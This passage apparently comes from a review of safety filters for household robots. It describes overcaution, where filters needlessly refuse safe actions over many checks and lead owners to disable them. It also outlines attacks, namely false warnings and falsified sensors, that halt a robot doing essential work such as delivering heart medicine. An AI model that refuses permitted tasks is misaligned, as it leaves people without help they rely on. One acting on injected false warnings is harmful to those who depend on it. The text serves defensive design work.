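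Small error rates add up over a chore. If a chore involves 30 checks and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions, about 26% of chores will include at least one needless refusal. If it wrongly blocks 0.1%, the share falls to about 3%. Owners who get a refusal every few chores will look for a way to turn the filter off, and a maker that wants good reviews may provide one.

An attacker can exploit this caution by making the robot stop. The false warnings that Steinberg and Gal tested work because a robot should stop when it is warned. An action filter won't block this, since standing still breaks none of its rules. If a model halts until the area is clear, anything the robot mistakes for a nearby person could also stop it. This matters most for a robot with an essential job, such as bringing someone their heart medicine.

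Filters that block every action they can't verify make it easier for an attacker to stop the robot from working. AuthGuard-R rejects actions if a signature, a clock or a record is missing, and Chepuri and Srivastava say it doesn't prevent an attacker from flooding the network or cutting the power. They suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a safe position and calling for help.

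A maker could build on this by having the robot stop for any warning, including one from a stranger, but carry on after a short time unless its own sensors also showed a hazard. If warnings kept coming, the robot would tell the owner. An attacker who can falsify the sensors could still keep the robot stopped, so any alarm for a missed dose of medicine should run on a device that the robot doesn't control.
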